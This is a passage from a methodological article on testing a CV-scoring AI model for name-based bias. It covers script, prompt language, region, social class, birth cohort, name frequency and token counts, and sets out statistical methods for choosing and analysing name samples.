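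Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo call this pattern script-gated bias. They conclude that an audit in English with romanized names can miss biases that appear when the same model works in another script. Their results support that conclusion for GPT-4o-mini on both tasks, but for DeepSeek only on authenticity.

### How far the rankings were inverted

The study also makes the stronger claim that transliterating the names under otherwise matched conditions can produce inversely correlated rankings. It makes this claim when discussing the mathematics task, but the numbers reported for that task rule it out. DeepSeek's correlations are all 0.90 or higher. For GPT-4o-mini, the six pairs across scripts have an average correlation of 0.66. Given the close agreement in the first two rows of the table, that average would be below 0.4 if even one of the six pairs had a correlation of zero or less.

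A matched comparison also has to keep the prompt language fixed. Each model has two such pairs per task: Latin letters against Chinese characters in Chinese prompts, and Latin letters against Thai script in Thai prompts. Excluding the mathematics pairs leaves only four, all on authenticity. The article discusses these by describing how individual groups shift, and the coefficients appear only in an appendix figure.

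A large move by a single group is weak evidence that two rankings are opposed. If Thai names rise from ninth to first and the other eight groups keep their order, each of the eight drops one place. The sum of squared differences is 64 + 8 = 72, and the rank correlation is 1 − 72/120 = 0.40, so the two rankings are still positively correlated. A negative correlation would also need to be large to mean much. With nine groups, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.7 to differ significantly from zero, so a value of −0.3 would fit unrelated rankings as well as opposite ones.

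The label "native script" is a separate problem because it fits only the Chinese names in Chinese characters and the Thai names in Thai script. In each of these conditions, the study transliterated the other eight groups' names into the script of the prompt. Russian names, for example, never appeared in Cyrillic, nor Iranian names in Persian script. The study therefore compares romanized names mostly with names that look foreign to a Chinese or Thai reader.

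This suggests another explanation for the fall of the Chinese names. The model may not have recognised them as Chinese when they were written in Thai letters, and so may not have made the association that had put them first. The article doesn't explain how the researchers converted 45,000 names into Thai and Chinese, so unfamiliar spellings could also have contributed.

For the CV test, the study's most relevant result is that both models placed Russian names high on mathematics and low on authenticity in every condition. The study doesn't show how the assistant would respond to "Анна Иванова", because the researchers left native-script names out of English prompts. They wanted combinations likely to occur in real use, which is reasonable for a survey of likely harms, but they couldn't measure how script and language interact.

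### One name in two kinds of Chinese writing

In *Characterizing Bias*, Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025) isolated script more tightly. Mainland China uses simplified characters and Taiwan uses traditional ones, so the surname Chen is written 陈 on the mainland and 陳 in Taiwan. The researchers gave eleven models, released between 2022 and 2025, lists of ten popular mainland names and ten popular Taiwanese names. They asked each model, in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, to choose one employee. Most models chose Taiwanese names more often, whatever the prompt language.

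Matching the names on popularity changed little, and balancing them by gender reduced the preference only somewhat. The researchers then used three women's names that were popular in both places, each written in simplified and in traditional characters. Most models now preferred the simplified version, and only Qwen-1.5 consistently chose the traditional one.

Lyu and colleagues count script among the partial explanations for the preference for Taiwanese names. But if models tend to favour simplified characters when the name is the same, as the reversal suggests, script should have helped the mainland names in the first experiment. The preference would then have to come from the names themselves, and the researchers did find that models favoured particular surnames. Three names are too few to settle this. Each model also saw both versions side by side, which may make the script more noticeable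 than it would be on a single CV.

Prompt language also changed how often models in this study gave a usable answer. Breeze, a model built for traditional Chinese, chose a valid name least often with simplified Chinese prompts and most often with English ones. When a cell has many refusals, its average describes only the answers the model gave, which is one more reason to report refusals by cell.

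### What a translation changes besides the language

Two prompts in different languages also differ in wording. In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) measured how much this matters using 362 test items, each with a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped continuation. A score of 0.5 means a model assigns both the same probability. Ten small open models averaged 0.536 in English and less in each of seven other languages, which could easily be mistaken for less bias.

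Kumar then reworded the English items by translating them into German, Finnish or Japanese and back, which typically moved a model's average by 0.008. The change from English to Spanish was 0.007, no larger than the effect of rewording. The change to Hindi was larger, at 0.030, but the lower average didn't show that the models were fairer. An item's English score had a correlation of 0.48 with its score after rewording but only 0.23 with its score after translation. Rewording items within Hindi gave a correlation of 0.84. The Hindi scores were therefore consistent with one another but followed a different pattern from the English ones, and the lower average could reflect that difference rather than weaker bias.

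The tester can use both checks. In the example above, language accounted for −2 points. If rewording the English prompt also moves the gap by 2 points, that figure is not evidence of a language effect, so the tester should use at least two or three wordings in each language. The tester should also compare the effects of individual names across languages, because two languages can have the same average gap even if the assistant marks down quite different names in each.

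Prompt language may matter less for current models. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) had models rate 34 regional identities on warmth and competence in Chinese and in English. The Chinese and English rankings correlated at 0.75 or higher for every model, and above 0.90 on competence for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. GLM-5.2 rated everyone lower in English, by 0.74 points on competence, but mostly kept the same order. In terms of the regression, language changed the general level ($\beta_3$) more than the gaps between groups ($\beta_5$). However, the prompts stated the region outright, and a name is a weaker and more ambiguous cue.

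### Addresses and universities

A Russian name on a real CV often comes with a Moscow address, a Russian university and a salary in roubles. Translators can add such details to a test by accident. If a translator replaces Boston with Moscow to make the Russian version of the accountant's CV sound natural, language and region change together.

Location has a strong effect of its own. *Nigerian Software Engineer or American Data Scientist* (2024) had language models recruit from profiles on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and swapped the locations among the United States, India, Nigeria and Poland. The models chose American profiles 31% of the time when the location was changed to India or Nigeria. They chose Nigerian profiles more often when the location was changed to the United States, at a rate of 74%.

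The applicant's university also affects scores. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, crossed names with universities in 30 evaluation tasks for four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) and GPT-4o-mini. Applicants from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) scored about 0.3 points higher on a ten-point scale than identical applicants from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador. The largest gap between name groups was 0.09 points and was not significant. The researchers infer that training has removed measurable discrimination by name, but they used only one name per group (John Smith, Juan Carlos Rodriguez and Omar Al-Hassan), which is far too few to support that conclusion.

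Their second experiment tried to separate a university's prestige from its country:

| | United States | Latin America | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher prestige | MIT: 7.758 | National Autonomous University of Mexico: 7.525 | 0.233 |
| Lower prestige | Framingham State: 7.467 | Guayaquil: 7.447 | 0.020 |

The reported effect of country is 0.126, the average of the two differences. Nearly all of it comes from the top row, where MIT is also far more prestigious than the Mexican university, so it may partly be an effect of prestige that the design didn't remove. Localising a CV presents the same difficulty, because no Russian university is the exact equivalent of Boston University.

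Ways of speaking and writing can vary by region too. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash (both 2024) score interview transcripts from 100 Indian and 100 British job seekers. Indian transcripts scored lower on all four measures, even after the researchers replaced names and places with placeholders. Changing the names in the Indian transcripts to signal a different gender, caste or region had no significant effect, so a test of names alone would have missed the gap between the Indian and British transcripts. That gap isn't necessarily bias, because the Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23 from one university, while half of the British ones were 30 or older and may have had more experience to describe. The researchers also didn't test whether putting a British name on an Indian transcript would change its score.

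Prompt language is a poor substitute for region. *CULEMO* (2025) tested whether models could judge what emotions people in different countries would feel in a given situation. Naming the country in the prompt improved accuracy over using the country's language alone, by 1 percentage point for GPT-4 in Spanish and by 21 in Hindi. A tester can also hold the language fixed and vary the country, as *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) did within English and within Spanish. That study used locally written posts instead of translations to keep the wording natural. However, it states that such texts don't isolate the effect of a language.

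For the CV test, the tester should write a Boston and a Moscow version of the CV, put both into both languages, and combine them with every name. Here are illustrative scores for the English versions:

| | Boston CV | Moscow CV |
|---|---|---|
| Emily Baker | 74 | 71 |
| Anna Ivanova | 73 | 72 |

A test that compared only Emily in Boston with Anna in Moscow would show a 2-point advantage for the Anglo-American name. In the full table, Emily is one point ahead in Boston and one point behind in Moscow, so the average effect of the name is zero. The average effect of the region is 2 points.

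With three groups, two scripts, two languages and two regions, the complete design has 24 cells, plus four cells without a name. If that is too many, the tester can keep all the cells for one region and only the realistic ones for the other. The tester should then report which interactions the design can't measure.

### When an answer should change

Some answers should depend on region, such as those that use measurement units. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026), models could usually infer a user's cultural background from a conversation and identify the units people there use, but they often failed to use those units in their answers. For time and quantity expressions, the models' defaults sometimes matched the conventions of the country where the model was made. An answer that ignores the user's background can still favour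 one culture, so a baseline without a name isn't culturally neutral.

Lyu and colleagues tested both kinds of case in one study. Besides the hiring task, they asked models for the everyday word for 110 items, such as the pineapple, that have different names in mainland China and Taiwan. Here a model should adapt to the script of the question, and the harm comes from failing to do so. Ten of the eleven models gave the right regional word more often for simplified prompts. On average, a model repeatedly used the mainland word for 37.5 items when the question was in traditional characters, and the Taiwanese word for 4.4 items when it was in simplified characters. In the hiring task, any consistent preference for one region's names was a bias, because the prompt said that all the employees had similar abilities.

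Before the test, the tester should decide which cues may change which outputs. If the assistant suggests a salary, it should use dollars for the CV with a Boston address and roubles for the one with a Moscow address, whichever name is on it. If it suggests roubles to Anna Ivanova in Boston, it has given her name more weight than her address. If the CV gives no address, the name is some evidence of where she lives, but guessing from it would be wrong mainly for people who have moved or whose parents did, so the assistant could ask instead.

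Scores need a stricter rule, which is that the name shouldn't change the score in either version of the CV. The Moscow version may reasonably score lower for a job that requires knowledge of American tax law if the applicant's experience is all in Russian tax law, but the name is irrelevant to that judgement.

A model working in Russian does not necessarily reflect Russian norms, including Russian views of men and women. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) compared the traits that models attributed to men and women in several languages with data from people in each country. A Claude model prompted in Korean separated the sexes on emotionality by 2.04 standard deviations, several times the difference in Koreans' descriptions of themselves. It could exaggerate the difference even when the prompt said that the candidate had already been selected for the job. Another model matched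 the Japanese average only because it overstated some traits and understated others. Even a perfect match wouldn't justify using a national average to score one applicant, because her CV is better evidence about her.

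## Checking what else the names signal

The crossed design separates a name from the script, language and city around it, but the name itself may still suggest a social class, a generation or a religion, and it may be common or rare in the text a model learned from. If the Anglo-American names on the list suggest richer or younger people than the Russian ones do, the tester may report a cultural gap that is due to wealth or age.

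### Social class

Parents' choice of name varies with their education and income. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) uses New York birth records from 1994 to 2012, which give the mother's race and education. About 92% of children named DaQuan had Black mothers, as did 92% of those named Jabari. But only 12.8% of the DaQuans' mothers had any college education, compared with 56.8% of the Jabaris'.

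Gaddis then surveyed 7,881 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw one of ten sets of 20 first names (eight mostly Black, eight mostly White and four Hispanic), either alone or with surnames, and said which race they associated with each name. They were less likely to read a name as Black if educated Black mothers favoured it. For example, they identified Jalen and Nia as Black less often than DaShawn and Tanisha.

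Dropping the names that people don't recognise as Black leaves a list that leans towards less educated families, so a perception test of race can make the class confound worse. The list was already unrepresentative, because only 18.9% of Black children in the New York records had a name that Black mothers gave more often than White mothers did. Gaddis also reviewed 89 discrimination experiments that used names to signal race. Only 17.5% had tested how people perceived the names, while 37.5% had reused names from Bertrand and Mullainathan or from another published list.

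Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) asked about class directly in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*. In five surveys, 11,530 people gave 151,899 ratings of 1,000 full names. They associated White and Asian names with the most education and income, followed by Black and then Hispanic names. In the largest survey, 5,631 people rated 600 names. On average, they placed White names between middle and upper class, and Black names between middle and lower or working class. The two distributions mostly did not overlap, though a few names fell within the other group's range.

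Stating a person's education only partly removes the class signal of their name. In the fifth survey, 1,858 people read that someone had a high school diploma, a state university degree or an Ivy League degree. They still placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with White names, although the gap was much smaller for Ivy League graduates. A CV showing eight years of experience as an accountant may therefore weaken the class signal without removing it.

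Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers in their experiment inferred class from the names. The two findings are compatible, because people may associate a name with a class when asked in a survey but not use that association when choosing whom to call.

### Birth cohort and religion

Names go in and out of fashion, so two lists with the same label can suggest different generations. Tonneau and colleagues took the 50 names most strongly associated with each combination of race and gender from each of three sources. For Black women, the list from Tzioumis's mortgage records includes names that suggest great-grandmothers, such as Bessie, Mamie and Minnie, while the one from the voter files of Rosenman and colleagues includes names that suggest schoolgirls, such as Jamya, Laniya and Taniyah.

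An age difference like this can matter more than the difference in race. Bhetwal and colleagues collected 300,000 choices between two names, 60,000 from each of five models (their abstract says six). They estimated how much each property of a name affected the choice. Converted to odds ratios, their coefficients are:

| Model | Female | Older | More popular | More associated with White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
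| Phi-3.5 mini | 1.55 | 1.90 | 1.79 | 1.20 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.63 | 1.38 | 1.20 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.28 | 0.93 | 1.03 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.78 | 1.41 | 1.31 | 0.98 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.20 | 1.41 | 1.51 | 1.12 |

A value above 1 means the property made a model more likely to choose the name. Gender had the largest effect in every model except Phi. Age had a larger effect than race in all five, though only slightly larger in Llama. The abstract reports a consistent preference for White names, but Llama and Gemma showed a very slight preference in the opposite direction. Comparisons between columns are rough because the paper doesn't specify the scales for popularity and race.

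The order of the two names affected the models' choices more than anything about the names themselves. The odds of choosing the first name were 2.5 to 22 times the odds of choosing the second, depending on the model. A tester who has the assistant compare two CVs should therefore show every pair in both orders.

Names can signal religion when they come from scripture, saints or the customs of particular communities. Tonneau and colleagues' voter-file list for White Americans has at least nine traditional Jewish names among its 100, including Yitzchok and Tzipora. Their voter-file list for Black Americans includes Mamadou and Fatou, which are common among Muslims in West Africa. A difference in results between these lists could partly reflect religion or immigration. The mortgage list of White names includes Maksim and Yana, which would belong to the Russian group in the CV test.

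### Frequency in training text and number of tokens

Models learn about names from text, and people write about some groups much more than others. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, counted how often 3,757 American first names appeared in reconstructions of the training text of four early models. In Wikipedia, the median White man's name appeared 28,455 times and the median Black woman's name 1,566 times. BERT, a model from 2018, kept 61.9% of White men's names as single tokens but 8.1% of Black women's names.

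In BERT, rarer non-White names tended to be closer to unpleasant words, but this result depends heavily on the words chosen. The correlation between name frequency and pleasantness was 0.49 with lists of 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words, and −0.02 with lists of eight. In GPT-2 (2019), it was close to zero with both sets of lists. Frequency can also strengthen a stereotype. BERT associated common women's names with family more strongly than it did rare ones.

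Wolfe and Caliskan also put every name into the same 1,000 sentences and found that the models' internal representations of rare names varied less from sentence to sentence. They attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the models had tied these names too closely to the few contexts in which they appeared in training. A second measurement had supported that explanation, but *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* (Wolfe, 2022) reported that this result no longer held once a programming error was corrected.

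Rare names usually have more tokens, so rarity and token count are hard to separate from each other and from race. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) chose 686 first names, with up to 30 for each combination of race, gender and token count. They put the names into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations and recorded which words in the wrong answers misled the model. With the name Nichelle, for example, wrong answers containing "violent" misled BERT in 183 of 5,457 cases, or 3.4%.

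Each name had a profile of error rates for several hundred words. An and Rudinger then checked whether a simple rule could predict which of two groups a profile came from. Guessing would be right half the time, but the rule was nearly always right for BERT, even when the groups differed only in race or only in token count. So each property has some effect that the other doesn't explain. Results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 (both 2019) were similar but weaker.

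High accuracy shows that the profiles differ consistently, but not that they differ by much. The experiment also didn't control for name frequency, so part of the apparent effect of token count may be due to rarity. *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models* (2023), another experiment on social reasoning, found that name frequency directly affected models' predictions.

Bhetwal and colleagues found that the names their models favoured had no fewer tokens than average, and they left token count out of their regression. But they used only the 500 most popular names per decade and sex, which probably included few long names. Token counts vary much more in the CV test, where the same name can have several times as many tokens in one script as in another.

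Rarity can also hide a bias. *Investigating Gender Bias in Turkish Language Models* (2024) compared Turkish and Kurdish names with pleasant and unpleasant words and reported no significant difference. It cautions that the Kurdish names may have been too rare in the training text for the models to pick up society's prejudice. However, almost all the p-values were close to 1, when they should have been scattered between 0 and 1 if there were no difference. This test is usually one-sided, in which case a p-value near 1 means that the difference ran opposite to the one expected.

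Rare names with no other special meaning make a good control. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested ten Chilean surnames associated with the elite, ten common ones and ten rare ones. For each surname, eight models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 5, divided 100 points among schools or universities of different status. All eight gave high-status institutions more points for the elite surnames than for the rare ones, so rarity alone couldn't explain the association.

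A high count can come from many mentions of one famous person rather than from many different people with the name. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord found that models continued "Donald is a" very differently from the same phrase with other names, because they associated the name with Donald Trump. Vladimir could cause the same problem in the CV test.

### Holding a property constant

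| Property | How to measure it | How to control it |
|---|---|---|
| Social class | Parents' education in birth records, or readers' ratings | Match names on the rating |
| Birth cohort | Median birth year in a national register | Draw every group from the same years |
| Religion | Readers' guesses, with "none" as an option | Leave out names with a clear religion, or analyse them separately |
| Frequency | Uses per million words of public text in the CV's language | Match within a factor of two, and add rare names as a control |
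| Tokens | The tested model's own tokenizer, run on the name as written on the CV | Compare names with equal counts, or include the count in a regression |

The number of tokens in a name depends on the tokenizer. For example, "Nancy" is one token in BERT and two in GPT-2. Name frequency should go into a regression as a logarithm, since Wolfe and Caliskan found that its effects appeared mainly on a logarithmic scale.

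Suppose class affects the score by $\gamma$ points per step on a rating scale. If $\bar{c}_A$ and $\bar{c}_B$ are the average class ratings of the two lists, the measured gap between them is

$$\text{Gap} = \beta + \gamma(\bar{c}_A - \bar{c}_B)$$

where $\beta$ is the gap at equal class. With illustrative averages of 3.5 and 2.7 and an effect of 1.5 points per step, class contributes 1.2 points. If the measured gap is 2 points, only 0.8 remains for everything else the groups' names signal.

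Matching removes the second term by choosing names with equal ratings. Stratifying sorts the names into bands (such as low, middle and high), compares the groups within each band, and averages the results. Regression keeps all the names, estimates $\gamma$ from them, and subtracts the class term.

All three methods struggle when the groups barely overlap. Suppose the ratings in both groups are normally distributed around those averages with a standard deviation of 0.3. Only about 9% of group A's names fall below the midpoint of 3.1, and only about 9% of group B's rise above it, so most of the list can't be matched. Regression can use the other names, but it becomes less precise. If $r$ is the correlation between group and class, the variance of the estimated gap grows by a factor of

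$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

Here $r$ is 0.8, so the tester needs nearly three times as many names for the same precision. To use the regression, the tester also has to assume that class has the same effect at ratings where one of the groups has almost no names.

Noisy ratings create a less visible problem. A group B name with a rating of 3.1 is unusually high for its group, and part of the reason may be that its few raters happened to be generous. If a share $\rho$ of the variation within each group is real and the rest is noise, names with equal ratings still differ in true class by an average of

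$$(1-\rho)(\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the group averages. With $\rho = 0.7$, the remaining difference is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 steps, almost a third of the original one. Having new people rate the selected names will reveal it.

The most serious drawback of matching is that matched names may signal the group less strongly, as Gaddis's results for Jalen and Nia suggest. Suppose a model recognises the group from 95% of typical names but only 60% of matched ones, and takes off 2 points whenever it recognises the group. Matching then shrinks the gap from 1.9 to 1.2 points, even though class has no effect. The tester therefore has to check again after matching how often the model recognises the group.

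As with familiarity, whether to remove the effect of class depends on the question. The unmatched gap is closer to what happens to the company's real applicants, but matching the names on class helps more in explaining why it happens.

### Asking people and models

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) used both people and models to test the names in its benchmark of hiring, lending and triage decisions. The 30 full names included Greg Walsh, Lakisha Washington and Jose Rodriguez, with five men's and five women's names each for White, Black and Hispanic Americans. Ten volunteers and four models saw the names without any profile and judged race, gender, social status and familiarity. Two of the models were commercial, and the other two were open Llama and Qwen models.

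| Judgement | Ten people | Four models |
|---|---|---|
| Intended race recognised | 100% | 100% for each model |
| Black names read as lower status | 56% | From 0% (Qwen) to 93% |
| White names read as lower status | 0% | 0% for each model |
| Hispanic names read as foreign-born | 95% | 70% (Llama) and 100% (Qwen) |

The names clearly signalled race, but most of the raters also inferred class from them. Morla and colleagues therefore treat any gap in their benchmark as a response to all the signals in a name, and don't interpret the Hispanic results as effects of race.

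The volunteers also rated how easy the names were to pronounce on a five-point scale. The researchers had expected White names to be easiest, but these averaged 4.60, compared with 4.89 for Black names. Geoffrey Schroeder was the hardest, at 3.1. Difficult pronunciation might therefore have explained why White men's names received the lowest scores in four of the hiring tests. When the researchers removed both Schroeders from the list, the direction of the result stayed the same in three of those four tests, which is weak evidence against pronunciation as the cause.

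Tonneau and colleagues got very different results when they asked models to infer race. These are the shares of requests with Black-associated names for which each model answered "Black":

| Source of the names | GPT-5.2 (2025) | Llama-3.1 8B (2024) | OLMo2 7B (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter files | 35.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Mortgage records | 11.9% | 4.7% | 0% |
| Ratings of perceived race | 8.6% | 4.7% | 0% |

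Morla and colleagues showed a full name by itself, so a surname such as Washington gave a second clue. Tonneau and colleagues gave only a first name, in a short note before a request for medical, salary or legal advice. They allowed the answer "Unknown", an option Morla and colleagues don't mention.

The answer format alone can change the result. When Abdullah X allowed models to answer that a surname was not enough information, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.7 Max and GPT-5.4 Mini did so every time. Yet all three had given the elite surnames significantly more high-status points when they had to answer. A forced question therefore measures what a model can infer, including inferences it is not willing to state when asked an open question.

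That probably explains part of GPT-5.2's low figures, since it usually answered "Unknown" when a request contained no clue. It doesn't explain Llama's, because Llama answered "White" to nearly all such requests. The instructions may have contributed. They were to give a best guess and, if unsure, to choose whichever race was more plausible given language patterns in the US population, where White people greatly outnumber Black people.

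The choice of names also mattered, because GPT-5.2 recognised four times as many names from the voter files as from the ratings. The voter-file list has names like Tyquan and Shaquana, while the ratings list includes Jackson, Naomi and Natasha. Many of Morla and colleagues' names come from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. Models' training data probably includes many papers that describe Lakisha and Jamal as Black names, so a perfect score on them is weak evidence of how well models recognise ordinary names.

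Asking a model what a name signals is also partly circular, as Morla and colleagues acknowledge, because its answer may draw on the same associations the probe is meant to measure. This is particularly harmful in matching. For example, the CV-scoring assistant might underrate Russian applicants because it wrongly associates Russian names with poverty. If the tester matches names using the assistant's own class ratings, the matched lists will contain the Russian names it underrates least, and much of the bias will disappear from the results. The ratings for matching should come from people or birth records. The model's answers are still useful for checking whether it recognises the group.

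Even then, a model that recognizes the status a surname signals may not score applicants differently because of it. Abdullah X also had the eight models score applicants for academic places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid. In five of the models, the score difference between elite and common surnames was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Models with stronger status associations did not reliably show larger differences (the correlation was 0.20, but eight models are too few for a precise estimate).

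Tonneau and colleagues found a closer connection. Llama recommended medical care 5 percentage points more often when it inferred that a user was Black than when it inferred that the user was White. The race the researchers intended to signal made a difference of only 0.4 points. These estimates pool names with dialect, earlier conversations and explicit statements, so they don't show how much a name alone would matter.

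### Matched pairs for the CV test

For the English CV, the tester should start with given names that were common among people born around 1996 and leave out any with a clear religious meaning. English-speaking readers then rate the class each name suggests from 1 to 5. Two names of the same sex can form a pair if their ratings differ by at most 0.3 and neither is more than twice as frequent in English text as the other. Here are six women's names with illustrative figures:

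| Name | Class rating | Uses per million words | CV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily | 3.7 | 40 | 74 |
| Kelsey | 3.2 | 4 | 72.5 |
| Kayla | 2.6 | 5 | 71.5 |
| Yulia | 3.3 | 3 | 72 |
| Svetlana | 2.8 | 5 | 71 |
| Ksenia | 3.5 | 0.8 | 70.5 |

Kelsey matches Yulia, and Kayla matches Svetlana. Emily has no match because it is at least eight times as frequent as any of the Russian names, and Ksenia has none because it is too rare to pair with any of the American names. The gap between the groups is 1.5 points over all six names but only 0.5 points over the two matched pairs. Class and frequency could explain the difference between the two gaps, although two pairs are far too few to be sure. The tester should report both gaps and look for a rare American name to pair with Ksenia.

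The surnames need the same treatment, and the tester should count tokens for the full name. English-speaking readers may also assume that most applicants with Russian or Chinese names are foreign-born, and no choice of typical names can prevent this. If every version of the CV states that the applicant has the right to work in the country, that at least removes one practical reason for a lower score.

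Class ratings are harder to get for the Chinese names. English-speaking readers may give nearly all of them the same rating because they can't tell one pinyin name from another. The names would then look matched, although a Chinese reader, or a model trained on Chinese text, might associate some of them with villages and others with educated city families. Chinese readers should also rate the names, written in characters.

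The tester also has to rebuild the pairs for the Russian CV. Келси (Kelsey) is rare in Russian text, while Юлия (Yulia) is one of the most familiar names, so the pair no longer matches. Ариадна (Ariadna) may be rare enough to pair with Келси, but Russian readers could well find it bookish and rate its class higher. If no Russian name matches on both class and frequency, the tester should keep the typical names and include both variables in a regression, which widens the margin of error.

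## How many names to use and how to read the result

Suppose the tester runs the accountant's CV 1,000 times under Anglo-American names and 1,000 times under Chinese names. For a conclusion about Chinese names in general, the sample size is the number of names rather than calls, so much depends on whether each set of 1,000 calls covers ten names or fifty. A hundred calls under each of ten names show very precisely how the assistant scores those ten, but little about the hundreds of other names that applicants have.

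### Ten names or fifty

Scores vary within a group for two reasons. Some names score higher than others, and the assistant gives different scores to the same CV under the same name. Let $\sigma_b$ be the standard deviation between names and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation between calls under one name. With $n$ names per group and $m$ calls per name, the standard error of the gap between two groups is

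$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{2\left(\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}\right)}$$

Here are illustrative results for 1,000 calls per group, with $\sigma_b = 4$ and $\sigma_w = 6$:

| Names per group | Calls per name | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1.81 | ±3.8 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.84 | ±1.7 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.48 | ±0.9 |

If the measured gap is 2 points, the ten-name test gives an interval from −1.8 to 5.8, and the fifty-name test gives one from 0.3 to 3.7. More calls would hardly help the ten-name test, because its standard error would still be 1.79 with an unlimited number of them. The tester needs about 70 names per group, with 20 calls per name, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points.

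A tester who treats all 1,000 calls as independent will get a standard error of 0.32 whatever the number of names. For ten names that is 5.6 times too small. The general factor is

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\,r} \qquad \text{with} \qquad r = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

where $r$ is the share of the variation that lies between names, here 0.31. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that such naive standard errors can be too small by a factor of three or more.

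Some large audits use few names. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of bias in peer review, collected 400,000 responses about named authors. It used four names for each combination of five racial and ethnic groups and two genders, or 40 names with 10,000 responses each. Facchini's 248,400 calls use only 36 founder names. A single run of 5,400 calls would almost certainly detect a small effect if the calls were independent, but each origin group has only six names. Facchini therefore uses the name as the unit of inference and warns that the origin comparisons have few clusters.

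How many names a tester needs depends on $\sigma_b$, which can be close to zero. *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2023) analysed an experiment that sent applications under 76 first names to human employers, and detected no differences in contact rate between names of the same race and sex. The estimated standard deviation of the contact rate was 1.0 percentage point across all names and 1.1 points across the four groups, so race and sex explained nearly all the variation. If the same were true of the CV-scoring assistant, ten names would do almost as well as fifty.

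Other results suggest large differences between names. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested 80 named versions of each résumé and found no significant overall difference between Indian surnames from protected castes and tribes and other surnames. But GPT-OSS-120B (2025) gave one weakened IT résumé 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar, from the protected group, and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) gave a surgeon's résumé 30 points under one name and 70 under another. In a third case, the résumé scored 23 points higher under the name from the protected group.

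Roy and colleagues picked these pairs after seeing the results. The highest and lowest of 80 random scores typically lie nearly five standard deviations apart, so the pairs are weak evidence about the names themselves. Testers can instead estimate $\sigma_b$ from their own data. They take the variance of the name averages, subtract $\sigma_w^2/m$, the part due to call noise, and take the square root.

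### Names as random effects

*Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells an old thought experiment about researchers who forget that their words are a sample. Two experimenters compare how people perform a task with nouns and with verbs, each testing a few randomly drawn words of each kind on many participants. They reach opposite conclusions, both statistically significant, because each result holds only for the words that experimenter drew. The psychologist Herbert Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973.

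The remedy is to treat names as random effects, modelling them as draws from a larger population of names. The term $u_{\text{name}}$ does this in the regression for the crossed design. If each name appears in both English and Russian prompts, the tester should also let the effect of language vary by name. Otherwise the estimated uncertainty about how the gap changes between the languages will be too small.

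Such models can be unstable, because each name belongs to only one group and the model has to separate the group's effect from those of its individual names. When Vohra and Ravikiran extended their ranking test to four times as much data, the model's interval became five times as wide. They switched to a simpler regression that allows for correlated errors among applications ranked together but treats their 40 names as fixed. Treating them as fixed may matter little in their data, where the estimated standard deviation between names was only 0.004 standard deviations of the outcome.

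A tester with a balanced design can avoid the problem by averaging the calls for each name and comparing the two sets of averages. In the first example of the CV test, three Anglo-American names averaged 74, 72 and 73, and three Chinese names averaged 71, 73 and 69. The gap of 2 points has a standard error of 1.3. With so few names, the 95% interval is wide, from −1.6 to 5.6, so the result is compatible with a large gap, no gap or a small gap in the other direction.

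Resampling by name makes fewer assumptions about how the scores vary:

1. From each group's list, draw as many names as it contains, with replacement, so that some names appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the calls for every name drawn, and compute the gap.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the gaps as the interval.

Resampling individual calls instead of names would reproduce the naive standard error. When the lists are very short, even resampling by name gives intervals that are too narrow, by about 11% with five names per group.

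A permutation test by name reassigns the group labels among the names. Six names can form two groups of three in only 20 ways, so a test with three names per group cannot give a one-sided p-value below 0.05. With ten names per group, there are 184,756 ways.

The tester should also leave out each name in turn and recompute the result. When Morla and colleagues did this with Claude Haiku in 2026, leaving out the most influential name, Allison Schroeder, changed the average range of scores across six groups by 3.29 points on a 100-point scale. The range was about 14 points.

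### Many groups and many comparisons

Three groups form three pairs, and testing each pair in two scripts and two prompt languages gives 12 comparisons. If names had no effect on the assistant's responses and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

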